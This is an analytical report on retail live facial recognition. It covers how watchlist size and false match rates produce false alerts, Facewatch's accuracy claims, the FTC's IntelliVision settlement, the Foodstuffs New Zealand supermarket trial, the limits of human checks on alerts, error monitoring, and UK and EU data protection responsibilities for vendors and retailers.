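Subject to those reservations, a shop with 2,000 pictures on its watchlist, 1,500 innocent visitors a day and a false match rate of one in a million would get about three false alerts a day, because each visitor would have about a one in 500 chance of setting one off.

If three listed people also come in each day and the system detects 90% of them, it produces 2.7 correct alerts a day on average. That makes 5.7 alerts in total, of which about 47% are correct. A guard who approached everyone the system flagged would be wrong slightly more often than right, even though the software makes a false match only once in a million comparisons.

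If the shop doubles its watchlist to 4,000 and the same three listed people come in, it gets about six false alerts a day, and only 31% of its alerts are right. This assumes that none of the 2,000 new people visit. If three of them also came in every day, the share would stay at 47%. Whether a new entry is useful therefore depends mainly on how likely that person is to come to this particular shop. Adding someone who steals 200 miles away will rarely catch a thief, but it exposes every visitor to another possible false match.

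| Number | In the example | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate | 1 in a million | The developer, through the software; whoever sets the threshold; the retailer, through its cameras and enrolment pictures |
| Pictures on the watchlist | 2,000 | The retailer for its own list; the vendor for a shared list, because it decides how widely and for how long to share entries |
| Innocent visitors | 1,500 a day | Nobody directly, though the retailer chooses which shops get the system |
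| Listed people who come in | 3 a day | Mostly the listed people themselves, though whoever builds the list can favour likely visitors |
| Share of them detected | 90% | The same firms that control the false match rate; a stricter threshold lowers both |

A false match rate of one in a million is realistic for some products. Grother used it in an example of a casino with 500 known cheats on its list and 10,000 visitors a day, which would get five false alerts a day. Amazon's published rate for Rekognition is similar, at up to 1.2 wrong matches per million comparisons. In the earlier example, that would mean three or four false alerts a day.

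The National Physical Laboratory's results for Corsight are far better. With 18,000 pictures on the watchlist, the laboratory put the chance of a false alert at about 1 in 5,700, which implies a false match rate of roughly one in 100 million. At that rate, the example shop would have about one false alert a month, and about 99% of its alerts would be right. But the laboratory scaled its figure down from the test in which three people caused false alerts, so it is a rough estimate. Most of the watchlist pictures were also police custody photographs, which are usually much clearer than stills from a shop's CCTV. The hundredfold difference between two credible figures is a good reason to test the shop's chosen product at its own entrance.

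A very low false match rate does not guarantee that most alerts are right. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were correct, or 99.5%. In a British Transport Police pilot, cameras scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and produced one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The pilot's false match rate was very low, but the system detected nobody on its watchlist, perhaps because hardly anyone on it came past.

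### What "99.98% accurate" could mean

Facewatch's claim of 99.98% accuracy could refer to at least four different things, and they have wildly different consequences for shoppers.

The company's accuracy figure can't be the share of individual comparisons that the software gets right. With one error in every 5,000 comparisons and 2,000 pictures on the list, about a third of innocent visitors would set off an alert.

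An accuracy figure might be the share of visitors whom the system treats correctly. This would sound impressive but be weak evidence that the system works well, because most visitors are not on the list. In the example shop, a system that never sent an alert would treat 99.8% of visitors correctly.

It may mean that 0.02% of innocent visitors set off a false alert. If Facewatch had 2,000 shops with 1,500 visitors a day each, there would be 600 false alerts a day, or 18,600 in a 31-day month. That would be more than a third of the 49,372 alerts that Biometric Update reported the company sent in October 2025.

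Facewatch's 99.98% figure probably means that 99.98% of the alerts sent to shops show the right person. The company credits the figure to its algorithms and human check together, so it covers the whole service, including the staff who discard bad matches. If so, about ten alerts were false in October, and about 100 in all of 2025. The volume of alerts gives Facewatch some support, because its shops average fewer than one alert a day each and so cannot typically be getting three false ones a day.

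Still, the standard is very demanding, since the example shop would have to go about five years between false alerts. The Decoder's *British stores turn to AI facial recognition against rising shoplifting rates* reports an earlier, lower claim of 99.85% accuracy from Facewatch's founder, Simon Gordon. If both figures count the same thing, the company has cut the share of wrong alerts from 15 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. That is possible, since the software has improved quickly, but the company may also have changed what it counts.

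Facewatch appears to count the errors itself. According to its privacy notice, it keeps all alerts for seven days so that its own analysts can review them for accuracy. Elsewhere in the notice, Facewatch says it keeps alert records for 48 hours for auditing, and that when shop staff click "no match" the alert is "deleted instantly". If the alert is literally deleted, the mistakes that staff catch could disappear before anyone counts them. According to a later passage, the alert is only removed from the shop's view, which is more plausible.

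In this kind of review, an analyst comparing pictures of two people who look very alike may make the same mistake as the colleague who approved the alert. Facewatch's super-recogniser got the Manchester match wrong, for example. Finding the true rate would require establishing who the flagged people were, at least in a sample. Big Brother Watch complains that such companies can "mark their own homework", and on this figure the complaint seems fair. An outside laboratory could measure the rate with a few hundred volunteers.

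Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show how many listed people the system misses, or whether its errors fall mainly on women or on Black and Asian shoppers. It presumably also counts a match as correct when the person was listed because of a false accusation. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* quotes a former guard at a shop with Facewatch cameras, who says that staff can "maliciously" add people to the list, which no test of matching would reveal.

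### IntelliVision and claims without evidence

An American regulator has punished IntelliVision, a vendor in San Jose, California, for accuracy claims it could not support. IntelliVision sold facial recognition software to manufacturers and other businesses. Its parent company built the software into home security systems and touch panels, which let residents in by recognizing their faces.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, IntelliVision advertised on its website from late 2018 to early 2024 that its facial recognition software had "zero gender or racial bias" and had been trained on millions of faces. It told trade customers that the software's accuracy was among the highest on the market, and promised that nobody could fool the system with a photograph or video.

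IntelliVision had sent algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and the published results showed error rates that differed by sex and region of birth. In December 2023 its software was not among NIST's best 100 at recognising that two pictures showed the same person. The "millions of faces" were pictures of about 100,000 people and altered versions of those pictures. The company's own tests of its anti-fraud feature were too weak to support an unqualified promise.

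The FTC announced a settlement with IntelliVision in December 2024, after a unanimous vote, and finalized it in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025). IntelliVision neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The settlement bars the company for 20 years from misrepresenting its software's accuracy or how well it works for different groups. Before making any claim about accuracy or bias, IntelliVision must have competent and reliable tests, conducted objectively by qualified people using methods that experts accept. It must record where the test pictures came from, how many people they showed and how they were altered, and keep any results that contradict the claim. The FTC says each violation could cost up to $51,744.

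Commissioner Andrew Ferguson wrote separately that "bias" has several meanings and that the complaint did not specify which it meant. But because IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, he argued, the company needed evidence for every meaning a reasonable customer might give it. The same reasoning applies well to "accuracy". Facewatch operates mainly in Britain, outside the FTC's usual jurisdiction, but a company that advertises 99.98% accuracy without saying what the figure measures should be able to support each reasonable reading or say which one it means.

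The case establishes that a vendor is responsible for what it tells its customers, even if another business builds the product into something else. This helps retailers choose between suppliers, but the FTC ordered IntelliVision to have tests behind its claims, not to test software it makes no claims about. A similar order would therefore do little about disclaimers such as those of Rite Aid's vendors. The FTC also did not allege that anyone had been locked out or wrongly accused, so the case does not settle what a vendor owes to people its software misidentifies.

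### How to divide the testing

Whether or not the vendor has made claims about accuracy, the developer should submit each major version of its software to NIST or a similar laboratory and publish the results for different groups. Only the developer can correct the underlying errors, and entering NIST's tests is free.

The vendor should then have an independent laboratory test the product with the thresholds, cameras and kind of enrolment pictures that its customers use. The vendor should give retailers the false alert rate for a watchlist of a stated size, preferably also expressed as false alerts per week for a shop like theirs. If the vendor sets the threshold, as Facewatch does, it should repeat the test before changing the threshold. If retailers can choose the threshold, the vendor should publish results for several, including the lowest it allows.

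The retailer should get these results before it signs a contract, and then run a trial in which staff don't approach anyone. It should decide in advance how many false alerts it will accept. The College of Policing suggests that British police should normally keep them below one in 1,000 passers-by. The example shop, at one in 500, would fail that test. A shop has no obvious reason to accept a worse rate than the police do, since its guards have less training and most of its suspects have done something less serious.

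Small retailers will object that they cannot do this testing, and they are partly right. Suppose a garden centre has 300 visitors a day and sees no false alerts in a month. When there are no errors in *n* attempts, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3 in *n*. After 9,000 visitors, the garden centre can therefore conclude only that fewer than about one visitor in 3,000 sets off a false alert. If 5% of its visitors are Black, it has tested the system on only 450 of them, and can conclude only that the rate for Black visitors is below about one in 150. Aшop this size would need years to find out whether the system was fair.

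But this is a reason to make the vendor do that part of the work. A vendor can spread the cost of one good test over thousands of shops, and a laboratory can detect rare errors by using a very large watchlist, as the National Physical Laboratory did. Subscriptions would cost a little more, and a few small vendors might drop out because they could not afford the test. Those drawbacks seem acceptable because the product's errors lead shops to accuse innocent people of theft.

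A small shop can manage the remaining checks. The owner can ask for the independent report and decline to buy if there isn't one. A few volunteers can walk through the door in the morning and after dark, with and without hats, to check that the camera gets a usable picture. For the first fortnight, the owner can review each alert without acting on it. These checks will not measure how often rare errors occur, but they should expose a badly placed camera or an enrolment picture that wrongly matches many customers, faults that would never appear in the vendor's laboratory tests.

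## Who should check alerts and track errors in use

A system that passes its tests can still go wrong months later, when a guard enrols a blurred picture or a software update changes the scores. After testing has estimated the error rate before launch, monitoring means counting how often the system is wrong once staff begin to act on its alerts, and making someone responsible for responding.

Checking alerts and tracking errors includes recording every alert and its outcome, counting false matches, removing the enrolments that cause them, adjusting the threshold, and stopping the system when errors pass a limit that the firms set in advance. The other steps depend on the records, and Rite Aid recorded no outcome for most of its alerts. A New Zealand supermarket company kept considerably better records while a regulator was watching, but it still could not say exactly how many customers it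 had wrongly approached.

### The New Zealand supermarket trial

Foodstuffs North Island franchises more than 300 food stores, including the New World and PAK'nSAVE supermarkets. From 8 February to 7 September 2024, 25 of its supermarkets used live facial recognition to look for repeat offenders and their accomplices. New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, had recommended a trial. In April 2024, he opened an inquiry into whether the system complied with the Privacy Act and whether it reduced serious crime more than less intrusive measures would.

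The system scanned 225,972,004 faces, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology*. That total counts the same person many times. The system deleted 99.999% of the scans within a minute and produced 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208 (69%). An average store had about one alert every three days.

The other 534 alerts were not necessarily false matches. Some people may have left before anyone could look at them properly, and staff may have been unsure about others.

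Two trained employees were supposed to check each alert before anyone acted on it. Supermarket News' *FSNI Facial Recognition Trial Ends* reports that staff then watched the person in about a quarter of cases, did nothing in another quarter, and asked the person to leave in just under half.

### Five mistakes, nine or more

When the trial ended, Foodstuffs North Island reported one misidentification and four cases in which staff established who a customer was only after speaking to them. O'Shea counted this as five errors in 875 approaches, or one in 175. But when the Commissioner published his findings, RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025) reported that nine people had been wrongly approached, two of whom staff had asked to leave. Nine errors in 875 approaches is about one in 97.

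The true number may be higher still. In *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, Mary Sagen, a campaigner writing for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, quotes a passage from the inquiry report that most coverage had missed. In it, the Commissioner counted up to 13 cases in which the staff check failed. Staff either approached someone before two people had verified the match or discovered afterwards that they had the wrong person. For another 104 alerts, the stores' notes were too poor to tell what had happened.

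Sagen adds these together and describes all 117 as failures of the check. That is an overstatement, because many of the 104 could have been correct matches with bad paperwork. But in 31 of the 104, the notes showed that staff had approached the person without recording whether it was the right one. If all 31 were mistakes, which is very unlikely, the error rate would be about one approach in 22 instead of one in 97. Without those records, nobody can now narrow that range.

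According to Sagen, the Commissioner found that Foodstuffs should have checked its watchlists for low-quality images before the trial, and that its failure to do so was one of four causes of a serious misidentification. Biometric Update's *New Zealand's privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* reports that the match threshold rose from 90% to 92.5% after two harmful errors, alongside changes to images, checks and training.

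The setting is now 93%, slightly above the Commissioner's recommendation, according to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026). This figure is a similarity score, although the company calls it an "accuracy level". It can't be compared with Facewatch's 99% because the two companies use different software.

### How much harm the system prevented

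Foodstuffs hired an analytics firm, Scarlatti, to evaluate the trial. Scarlatti estimated that facial recognition had reduced serious harm, meaning assaults, verbal abuse and disorderly conduct, by 16%. The company's early estimate of the number of incidents prevented was 130, RNZ (2024) reported about 100 from the final evaluation, and Foodstuffs now gives 115.

Scarlatti's director, Adam Barker, told RNZ that about half the reduction came from staff approaching people. The rest presumably came from staff watching them or from offenders staying away. A shop that stopped approaching people after alerts might therefore keep some of the benefit and avoid most wrongful accusations, although the trial did not test that.

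Scarlatti has continued measuring since the trial. By the beginning of July 2026, it estimated that 369 serious incidents had been avoided, with serious harm down 13%, shoplifting down 23% and breaches of trespass notices down 31%. The fall in serious harm is slightly smaller than during the trial, but still worthwhile for checkout staff.

These estimates have weaknesses. Scarlatti planned to compare the 25 stores with others that had no facial recognition, but according to Sagen, the comparison stores lost interest and reported less as the trial went on. Any incidents they failed to report would have made them look safer than they were and the benefit of facial recognition look smaller. A more serious problem is that the stores were not chosen at random, and stores with an unusually bad year tend to improve afterwards whatever they install.

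Some crime may also have moved to nearby stores. Foodstuffs South Island, a separate company, ran its own trial and reported in its *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) that incidents rose in its other stores near the trial stores.

Webster concluded in June 2025 that the North Island trial had complied with the Privacy Act. The intrusion was high because the cameras collected every visitor's face, but the safeguards reduced it to an acceptable level. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's summary of the findings, *FRT Inquiry* (2025), he also urged caution because the technology came from overseas and lacked training data for New Zealand's population. He could not be confident that it treated Māori and Pacific people fairly, so he insisted on "robust operational processes including human checks". In the office's announcement, *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry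 results announced*, he asked for continuing review, including of how skin tone affects accuracy and the way stores respond.

The trial could not show whether the software was biased. O'Shea found that Foodstuffs had gathered no evidence on bias and did not know the ethnicity of the people it had misidentified. The South Island company has since described its software as trained on people "similar to the New Zealand population". But both companies use the same product, Imagus, from the Australian vendor Vix Vizion. Either Vix Vizion has retrained it since the inquiry, or somebody is mistaken. Vix Vizion could easily confirm which is true.

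### What New Zealand's code requires

New Zealand has specific rules for this technology. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025* (2025) took effect on 3 November 2025 for new systems and on 3 August 2026 for those already running, such as the one at Foodstuffs.

Under rule 1, an organisation may collect faces for matching only if the matching is effective, a less intrusive method would not work as well, and the organisation has reasonable safeguards in place. It must also have good grounds to believe the use is proportionate. Privacy risks include misidentification and a higher risk for one ethnic group than another. If the benefit is mainly to the retailer, it must outweigh the privacy risk "to a substantial degree".

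A retailer that cannot yet show that its system is effective may run a trial for up to six months and extend it once for up to six more. The safeguards have to be in place from the first day, and only the proof of effectiveness, including the comparison with other methods, can wait until the end of the trial.

Rule 8 requires a firm to take reasonable steps to make sure biometric information is accurate before anyone uses it. Under rule 7, a firm that corrects this information must, where practicable, tell everyone it gave the information to, including every shop that received the wrong entry through a shared watchlist.

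The code doesn't tell a retailer to log the outcome of each alert or set a limit on errors. But a retailer would probably struggle to show that its system is effective and proportionate without knowing how often staff approach the wrong person.

No rule applies specifically to vendors, because the duties fall on whoever collects, holds or uses the information. A retailer that gives facial data to a vendor must do everything reasonably within its power to prevent misuse, so it has much of the responsibility for supervising the vendor. A vendor that ran a shared watchlist for its own purposes, as Facewatch does in Britain, would probably have to follow the rules itself. A vendor that only licensed its software would not, even if the software caused the errors.

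The Office of the Privacy Commissioner said in late September 2026 that it was still writing detailed guidance on facial recognition for shops and had no release date (*How retailers can protect personal information*, 2026). Retailers have started using the technology without waiting for that guidance. In December 2026, Woolworths told RNZ that it was trialling facial recognition in two Auckland supermarkets, citing a 360% rise in incidents with weapons over four years (News Wire, *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets*, 2026).

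### How well people compare faces

The Commissioner's approval depended on human checks, but people are much worse at matching strangers' faces than at recognising friends, and most don't realise this. In laboratory tests with clear photographs and no time limit, volunteers typically get 10% to 20% of pairs wrong when judging whether two faces belong to the same person.

Experience at matching faces helps less than one might expect. In some tests, passport officers have done no better than students. Super-recognisers and forensic examiners, who have long training in comparing faces feature by feature, do clearly better, but both still make mistakes. Seeing the person face to face doesn't help much either. In a British experiment in the 1990s, supermarket cashiers accepted about half of the credit cards that carried a photograph of someone other than the shopper.

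Volunteers are more likely to judge two faces to be the same person when the faces are labelled that way, even if the label is wrong, and an alert is such a label. Reviewers also tend to miss mismatches when mismatches are rare. More accurate software could therefore make the human check less reliable, because almost every alert would be correct.

Supermarket staff in New Zealand caught 98% of the software's errors if all 534 unconfirmed alerts were false matches and only nine others got through. That would be much better than the volunteers did, but it is close to the best possible reading of the figures. Some of the 534 were probably real offenders, and the nine are only the mistakes that came to light. Many of the false matches may also have been easy to spot at the original threshold of 90%.

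Having two people check each match is sensible, but how much it helps depends on whether they judge independently. Suppose each employee wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If they judge separately and their mistakes are unrelated, both will wrongly confirm only one in 100. If the second employee just agrees with the first, the rate stays at one in ten. In practice, the rate will fall somewhere between, because a shopper who closely resembles an offender is likely to fool both. Foodstuffs requires two people to verify each match. It could improve this check at no cost by requiring the second to decide before hearing the first one's answer, which its published procedure does not do.

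### Remote analysts and guards

At Foodstuffs, both reviewers work in the store. At Facewatch, one of the company's own analysts checks alerts before the shop's staff do. Each arrangement catches mistakes the other would miss.

A vendor can choose its analysts by testing them, and they work away from the shop, so they aren't facing an angry customer or remembering last week's theft. The vendor could also keep testing them by mixing known mismatches into the queue of alerts, much as airports insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray screeners' work. It would then know how many false matches each analyst lets through. A store with one alert every three days would have too few decisions to measure this.

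But a remote analyst sees only two pictures and has to decide quickly for the alert to be useful. The analyst can't tell whether the guard will walk up to the right person, and can't see that the visitor is a foot shorter than the man in the incident report.

A guard can see a shopper's height, build and way of moving, may recognise a regular customer, and can wait before acting. But guards work under pressure, may be frightened and have often had very little training in comparing faces. A guard who knows that an expert has already approved the match also has less reason to question it.

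The vendor's analyst, where there is one, should decide whether the two pictures show the same face. The shop's employee should then confirm that the customer in the aisle is the person the camera saw, and look at the match again. If either is unsure, nobody should approach the customer. A corner shop with one person behind the till can't have two employees check every alert, but it could use a remote analyst for the second check. A large chain with a central security team could employ its own analysts instead of using the vendor's.

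### What each firm can see

Only the people in the shop know what happened after an alert, including whether the customer protested, showed a driving licence or turned out to be somebody else. Whoever receives the alerts from many shops can spot patterns, such as one picture that keeps matching strangers or one store where staff reject nearly every alert.

Sometimes the retailer, rather than the vendor, has the overview of alerts across stores. When a Foodstuffs store has an alert, the system emails a record without the face image or template to the company's head office, and the company keeps it for three years. Each store has its own watchlist, so a bad entry can harm people only at that store. The vendor, Vix Vizion, sees personal information only for support and maintenance, and may not use it to train its software. This is good for customers' privacy, but the vendor may never hear about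 an error unless Foodstuffs reports it.

In the South Island, stores share regional and island-wide watchlists, and a central team must approve each new entry. A bad entry could reach many more stores this way, but the central team has a better chance of catching it first. The alerts go through Auror's platform, which holds the data on the company's behalf.

A firm that has all the alerts can still misread them if it counts the wrong thing. The South Island company reports "zero false positives" in its trial, but in the same assessment it classes an alert as a false positive unless two employees confirm it. By that rule, zero false positives would mean that staff confirmed every alert. In the North Island, staff using the same vendor's software confirmed 69% of alerts.

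The South Island result could be real, because of better pictures or a higher threshold, or "false positive" may mean something narrower in the results than in the procedure. On its website, Foodstuffs South Island describes 531 confirmed matches in three Christchurch stores "with no misidentifications", which suggests that it counted only mistakes that the human check missed. If so, the result is encouraging, but even with no errors in 531 matches, the true rate could be as high as one in 177. The company would also have published nothing about how often its software was wrong.

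Neither the vendor nor the retailer learns about errors that nobody reports. A shopper who is asked to leave may be too embarrassed to argue, and the employee then has good reason to record the match as correct. Four of the five mistakes that Foodstuffs first acknowledged were discovered because staff and customers talked. Error totals would not include people who left without objecting.

Retailers can find some of these cases. Each month, head office could take a random sample of approaches and have someone who was not involved compare the store's CCTV with the enrolment picture. Staff could also give everyone they approach a card with the alert's reference number and a contact address. An innocent person could then easily report the mistake after leaving the store, and the company could link the complaint to the right alert.

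### Who records, who analyses and who can stop the system

The employee who deals with an alert should record the result, because nobody else knows it. The software should offer four options: right person, wrong person, could not tell, or person not found. It should also include a field for what staff did, and keep the alert open until someone has filled in both. A vendor that designs the screen has to build this in.

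The firm that can see all the alerts should analyse them. That is the vendor for a shared list like Facewatch's, and head office for a chain that runs its own system. Head office should regularly send the vendor a count of false matches, without any face images, so that the vendor can compare it with other customers' results.

| Task | Who should do it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Record the outcome of an alert | The employee who dealt with it | Before the alert closes |
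| Look for entries and stores with too many errors | The firm that sees all the alerts | Automatically, every day |
| Suspend a single entry | Either firm | At the first confirmed false match, until someone has checked the picture |
| Stop staff acting on alerts in a store | The store manager, head office or the vendor | When errors pass the agreed limit |
| Tell other shops about a wrong entry | The firm that runs the shared list | The same day |

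Foodstuffs reviews its watchlists every quarter and immediately deletes an entry if it finds evidence of inaccuracy, bias or a mistake in the process. The immediate deletion is excellent, but a daily automatic check would catch a bad picture much sooner than a quarterly review.

Foodstuffs also promises regular reviews of the system's performance, but it has not published how many errors would require a store to switch the system off. Such a limit is hard to set because serious errors are rare. Suppose a retailer decides to tolerate no more than one wrongful approach in 200. The 25 trial stores made about 870 approaches, so four or five mistakes would be consistent with that limit. If the true rate were one in 200, nine or more mistakes would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, so nine would be good evidence that the error rate was above the retailer's limit.

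A single store made only about 35 approaches during the trial. One mistake could easily be chance, but at a rate of one in 200, a store would make two or more only about 1% of the time. A reasonable rule would be to investigate after one wrongful approach and, after two within about six months, to send the store's alerts to a reviewer instead of the guards. Across 25 stores, this rule would occasionally stop alerts to guards at a store that had merely been unlucky. That would do little harm, since the store would go back to the security it had before. If a single error is serious enough, such as one that leads to a search or a call to the police, the store should stop sending alerts to guards at once.

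A low error total can also hide a problem with particular groups. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that Essex Police paused its live facial recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, even though it had reported only one incorrect alert from more than 383,000 match attempts. A shop's rule should likewise let someone stop the system because of who is being misidentified, even when the total is low.

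Either the vendor or the retailer should be able to stop a store's alerts without the other's permission. Before the alerts restart, someone outside the store should establish what went wrong. The vendor loses little from a short pause, but the store manager may be under pressure to get the system back before the weekend.

Deleting a wrong entry from a shared list prevents new alerts, but a guard who has already thrown someone out because of it may still remember and suspect them. The firm that runs the list should therefore tell every shop that received an alert from the entry, and any police force, that the person did nothing wrong. New Zealand's rule 7 takes a similar approach, and it would be a good rule for other countries too.

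### The cost and the extra data

Recording an outcome takes perhaps two minutes, which should address any objection retailers could make that their staff are too busy. At the rate seen in the New Zealand trial, it would take each store less than two and a half hours over seven months. Even at the three Christchurch stores, which each had about two confirmed matches a day, it would take only a few minutes a day.

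The second reviewer costs more, particularly at night, and the random CCTV checks would take up staff time at a chain. A small shop can leave the analysis to its vendor. A shop that is too busy to record whether its alerts identified the right person should probably not ask people to leave because of them.

The privacy objection is stronger, because studying false matches requires keeping information about innocent people, and shops have not always protected such information well. In December 2025 the Commissioner named two PAK'nSAVE stores for failing to properly supervise outside security firms whose guards had shared images of customers, including a former MP. The case, reported in RNZ's *Privacy Commissioner names supermarket where photo of former MP was leaked* (2025), did not involve facial recognition, but records of misidentified shoppers would be just as easy to leak.

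Most monitoring doesn't need images of faces, however. A record of the time, store, watchlist entry, score and outcome is enough to find a bad entry, and Foodstuffs already keeps something like this for three years. Images are needed only to find out why a particular match went wrong. Foodstuffs deletes the visitor's image at midnight, which may be too soon for a customer who complains the next morning, unless the ordinary CCTV still shows the incident. The South Island company keeps the image from an unconfirmed alert for 72 hours. Keeping it for a week would give most people time to complain, but only a few reviewers should be able to open it, and a complaint should pause deletion.

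To check for bias, shops could also have the reviewer note an estimate of the sex, age group and ethnicity of anyone wrongly matched, with no name or picture. The Home Office planned to record anonymous demographic details of any false match in a trial of live facial recognition at the border, but there were no false alerts among about 7,500 faces, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK POC of live facial recognition*. Such estimates are crude, and nine cases would be far too few to show a pattern, but a vendor that combined them from hundreds of shops might see one.

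A shop that keeps no records of errors can also end up holding more data on innocent people. Under the South Island company's procedure, the picture from a confirmed match stays on the offender's record in Auror's platform for seven years. If two employees wrongly confirm a match, an innocent shopper's picture goes on the offender's record and stays there for those seven years unless someone notices the mistake.

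## Who regulators hold responsible

Good records of wrong alerts help shoppers only if somebody can make a careless firm act on them. In Britain, Australia and the European Union (EU), that is mainly the job of data protection regulators. In cases about shops, they have mostly faulted retailers. They can act against a vendor only if it has legal duties of its own, which in Britain and the EU depend on what it does with people's facial data.

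### Controllers, joint controllers and processors

Britain kept the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) when it left, so UK and EU law still define controllers and processors in almost the same words. A controller decides the purposes and means of using personal data, which roughly means why and how it is used. Joint controllers make those decisions together. A processor handles data only on a controller's behalf and follows its instructions.

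Regulators look at what each firm does and treat the label in the contract as evidence at most. Under Article 28, a processor that starts deciding the purposes and means for itself becomes a controller for that use. For example, a vendor that searches a supermarket chain's own watchlist exactly as the chain instructs is a processor. If the vendor also copies the pictures to train software for other customers, it becomes the controller of that copying.

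The "means" part of the test is harder to apply, because every processor makes some technical choices. European regulators distinguish essential choices from practical ones, such as which server to buy. Only a controller can make the essential choices, which include whose data to use, how long to keep them and who may see them. The match threshold is hard to classify because it resembles a technical setting but affects how many innocent people a guard will approach. A vendor that sets it alone therefore has a weak claim to be acting only on the retailer's instructions.

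The most useful case on joint control also involves a retailer, the German online clothes shop Fashion ID. It put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked it. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that the shop and Facebook jointly controlled the collection and sending of those data, because the shop had made the collection possible and both firms gained from it commercially. But the shop was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards.

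A year earlier, the same court had ruled in a case about Facebook fan pages that a firm can be a joint controller without seeing the data, and that joint controllers need not be equally responsible. Both rulings date from before Britain left the EU, and British courts generally still follow them.

Joint controllers must agree openly on who does what and tell the public the main points. A person can use their data protection rights against any of them, whatever the agreement says. If the retailer and vendor are joint controllers, a wrongly accused shopper could demand a correction from either one without first working out which made the mistake.

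### What role a shared watchlist creates

Facewatch easily meets the test for a controller, and it calls itself the controller "for all personal data we process" in its privacy notice. It decides which suspicions qualify for the list, how long entries last and which shops receive an alert. No single shop could instruct it to do otherwise, because the list serves the whole network. Facewatch also reviews past alerts for its own purpose of improving accuracy.

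It is less clear whether each shop is a joint controller. Facewatch describes itself as a "distinct data controller", which is consistent with how its agreement with retailers divides responsibilities by activity.

The Fashion ID ruling suggests that the shop and Facewatch share responsibility, at least for the camera at the door. By choosing to install the camera, the shop sends every customer's face to Facewatch, much as Fashion ID, an online clothes shop, sent its visitors' data to Facebook. Both firms also want the scanning done, and Facewatch justifies it by a legitimate interest that it says it shares with its subscribers.

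A retailer buys a fixed service and can neither see nor change the shared list, but it may still share responsibility. Companies with Facebook fan pages also had little control over Facebook, and they were held jointly responsible with it. The most natural reading is that the retailer and Facewatch jointly control the scanning at the shop's door, Facewatch alone controls the wider list, and the retailer alone controls how its staff respond. No British court or regulator has publicly confirmed this.

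An algorithm developer that licenses its software and never receives a shopper's picture has none of these roles. A cloud company that compares faces on a client's instructions is a processor, whose own duties are mainly to keep data secure. In March 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined a processor for the first time. Advanced, which supplied software to the National Health Service, had to pay £3.07 million for weak security before a ransomware attack. But the controller is responsible for keeping data accurate, so if the vendor is only a processor, the retailer can bear most of the legal responsibility for a false match.

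A police force that directs a business to look for particular people may become the controller, with the business as its processor, according to the ICO's *The use of live facial recognition technology in public places* (2021), a formal opinion on the law. Whether the police would be the controller for Facewatch's planned alerts to them could therefore depend on who chooses the faces.

### The "accountability gap"

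The ICO based its 2021 opinion on 14 actual or proposed uses of live facial recognition, 11 of them for surveillance. It had completed investigations into six. All the organisations involved had stopped using the technology, and the ICO closed those cases with advice and no further action.

The ICO had found that some buyers did little to question vendors' claims. They repeated accuracy rates without clearly understanding where the figures came from or whether they suited the planned use. It warned that this could create an "accountability gap", in which an organisation relies on a product it does not understand.

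The ICO held the buyer responsible. As the controller, the buyer must properly check an off-the-shelf product before installing it and make sure it has suitable privacy protections built in. "Controllers, not technology vendors, are responsible for this under the law," the ICO wrote. It only recommended that vendors reduce bias, be open about their systems' accuracy, and explain to customers how the systems work.

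This is clear and probably the right reading of the GDPR, but it leaves the checking to the firm that is often worst at it, especially if that firm is a small shop.

Under the opinion, controllers should also treat a match as a statistical estimate, not a fact, and put only accurate pictures of known origin on a watchlist. A watchlist is less likely to be lawful if it lists people suspected of minor offences or includes people with no reason to be near the camera. Rite Aid's practice of sending alerts in Los Angeles about a watchlist entry from the Bronx would have been hard to justify under that last standard.

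The ICO's remark about vendors applies to firms that sell a system for others to run. A vendor that runs the system and its watchlist is also a controller, which is why the ICO could investigate Facewatch.

### The Facewatch investigation

On 9 February 2022 the ICO sent Facewatch its assessment of the company's compliance. It accepted that preventing crime was a legitimate aim but found that Facewatch had failed to balance that aim against people's rights and freedoms. In its later closure letter, the ICO (2023) listed the breaches, which concerned fairness, transparency, the purposes for which Facewatch used data, how long it kept the data, and its legal grounds for using personal data, including biometric data and criminal allegations. The ICO also cited the GDPR's recital on protecting children and the British legal condition for using sensitive data to prevent unlawful acts.

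The list does not include accuracy, one of the GDPR's basic principles, so the ICO did not decide whether Facewatch was to blame for wrongful identifications. The published letter, which the ICO partly redacted, also contains no finding against any retailer.

Big Brother Watch's complaint about Facewatch and Southern Co-op cannot have started the ICO's inquiry, because the group complained in July 2022, five months after the ICO had sent its assessment. Big Brother Watch (2023) wrote that the ICO had announced its investigation after receiving the complaint, and presented the outcome as a vindication. The findings do support much of what the group said.

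Facewatch sent the ICO more information in March and November 2022 and promised changes. The ICO blacked out the details in the letter but described some publicly. According to the ICO's *Balancing people’s privacy rights with the need to prevent crime* (2023), Facewatch had cut the data it collected by focusing on repeat offenders and people who commit significant offences. It had also appointed a data protection officer and agreed to keep vulnerable people off the list.

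On 28 March 2023 the ICO closed the case without enforcement. It advised Facewatch to audit its policies regularly and keep its risk assessments up to date, and warned that it would look at the matter again if anyone reported further incidents.

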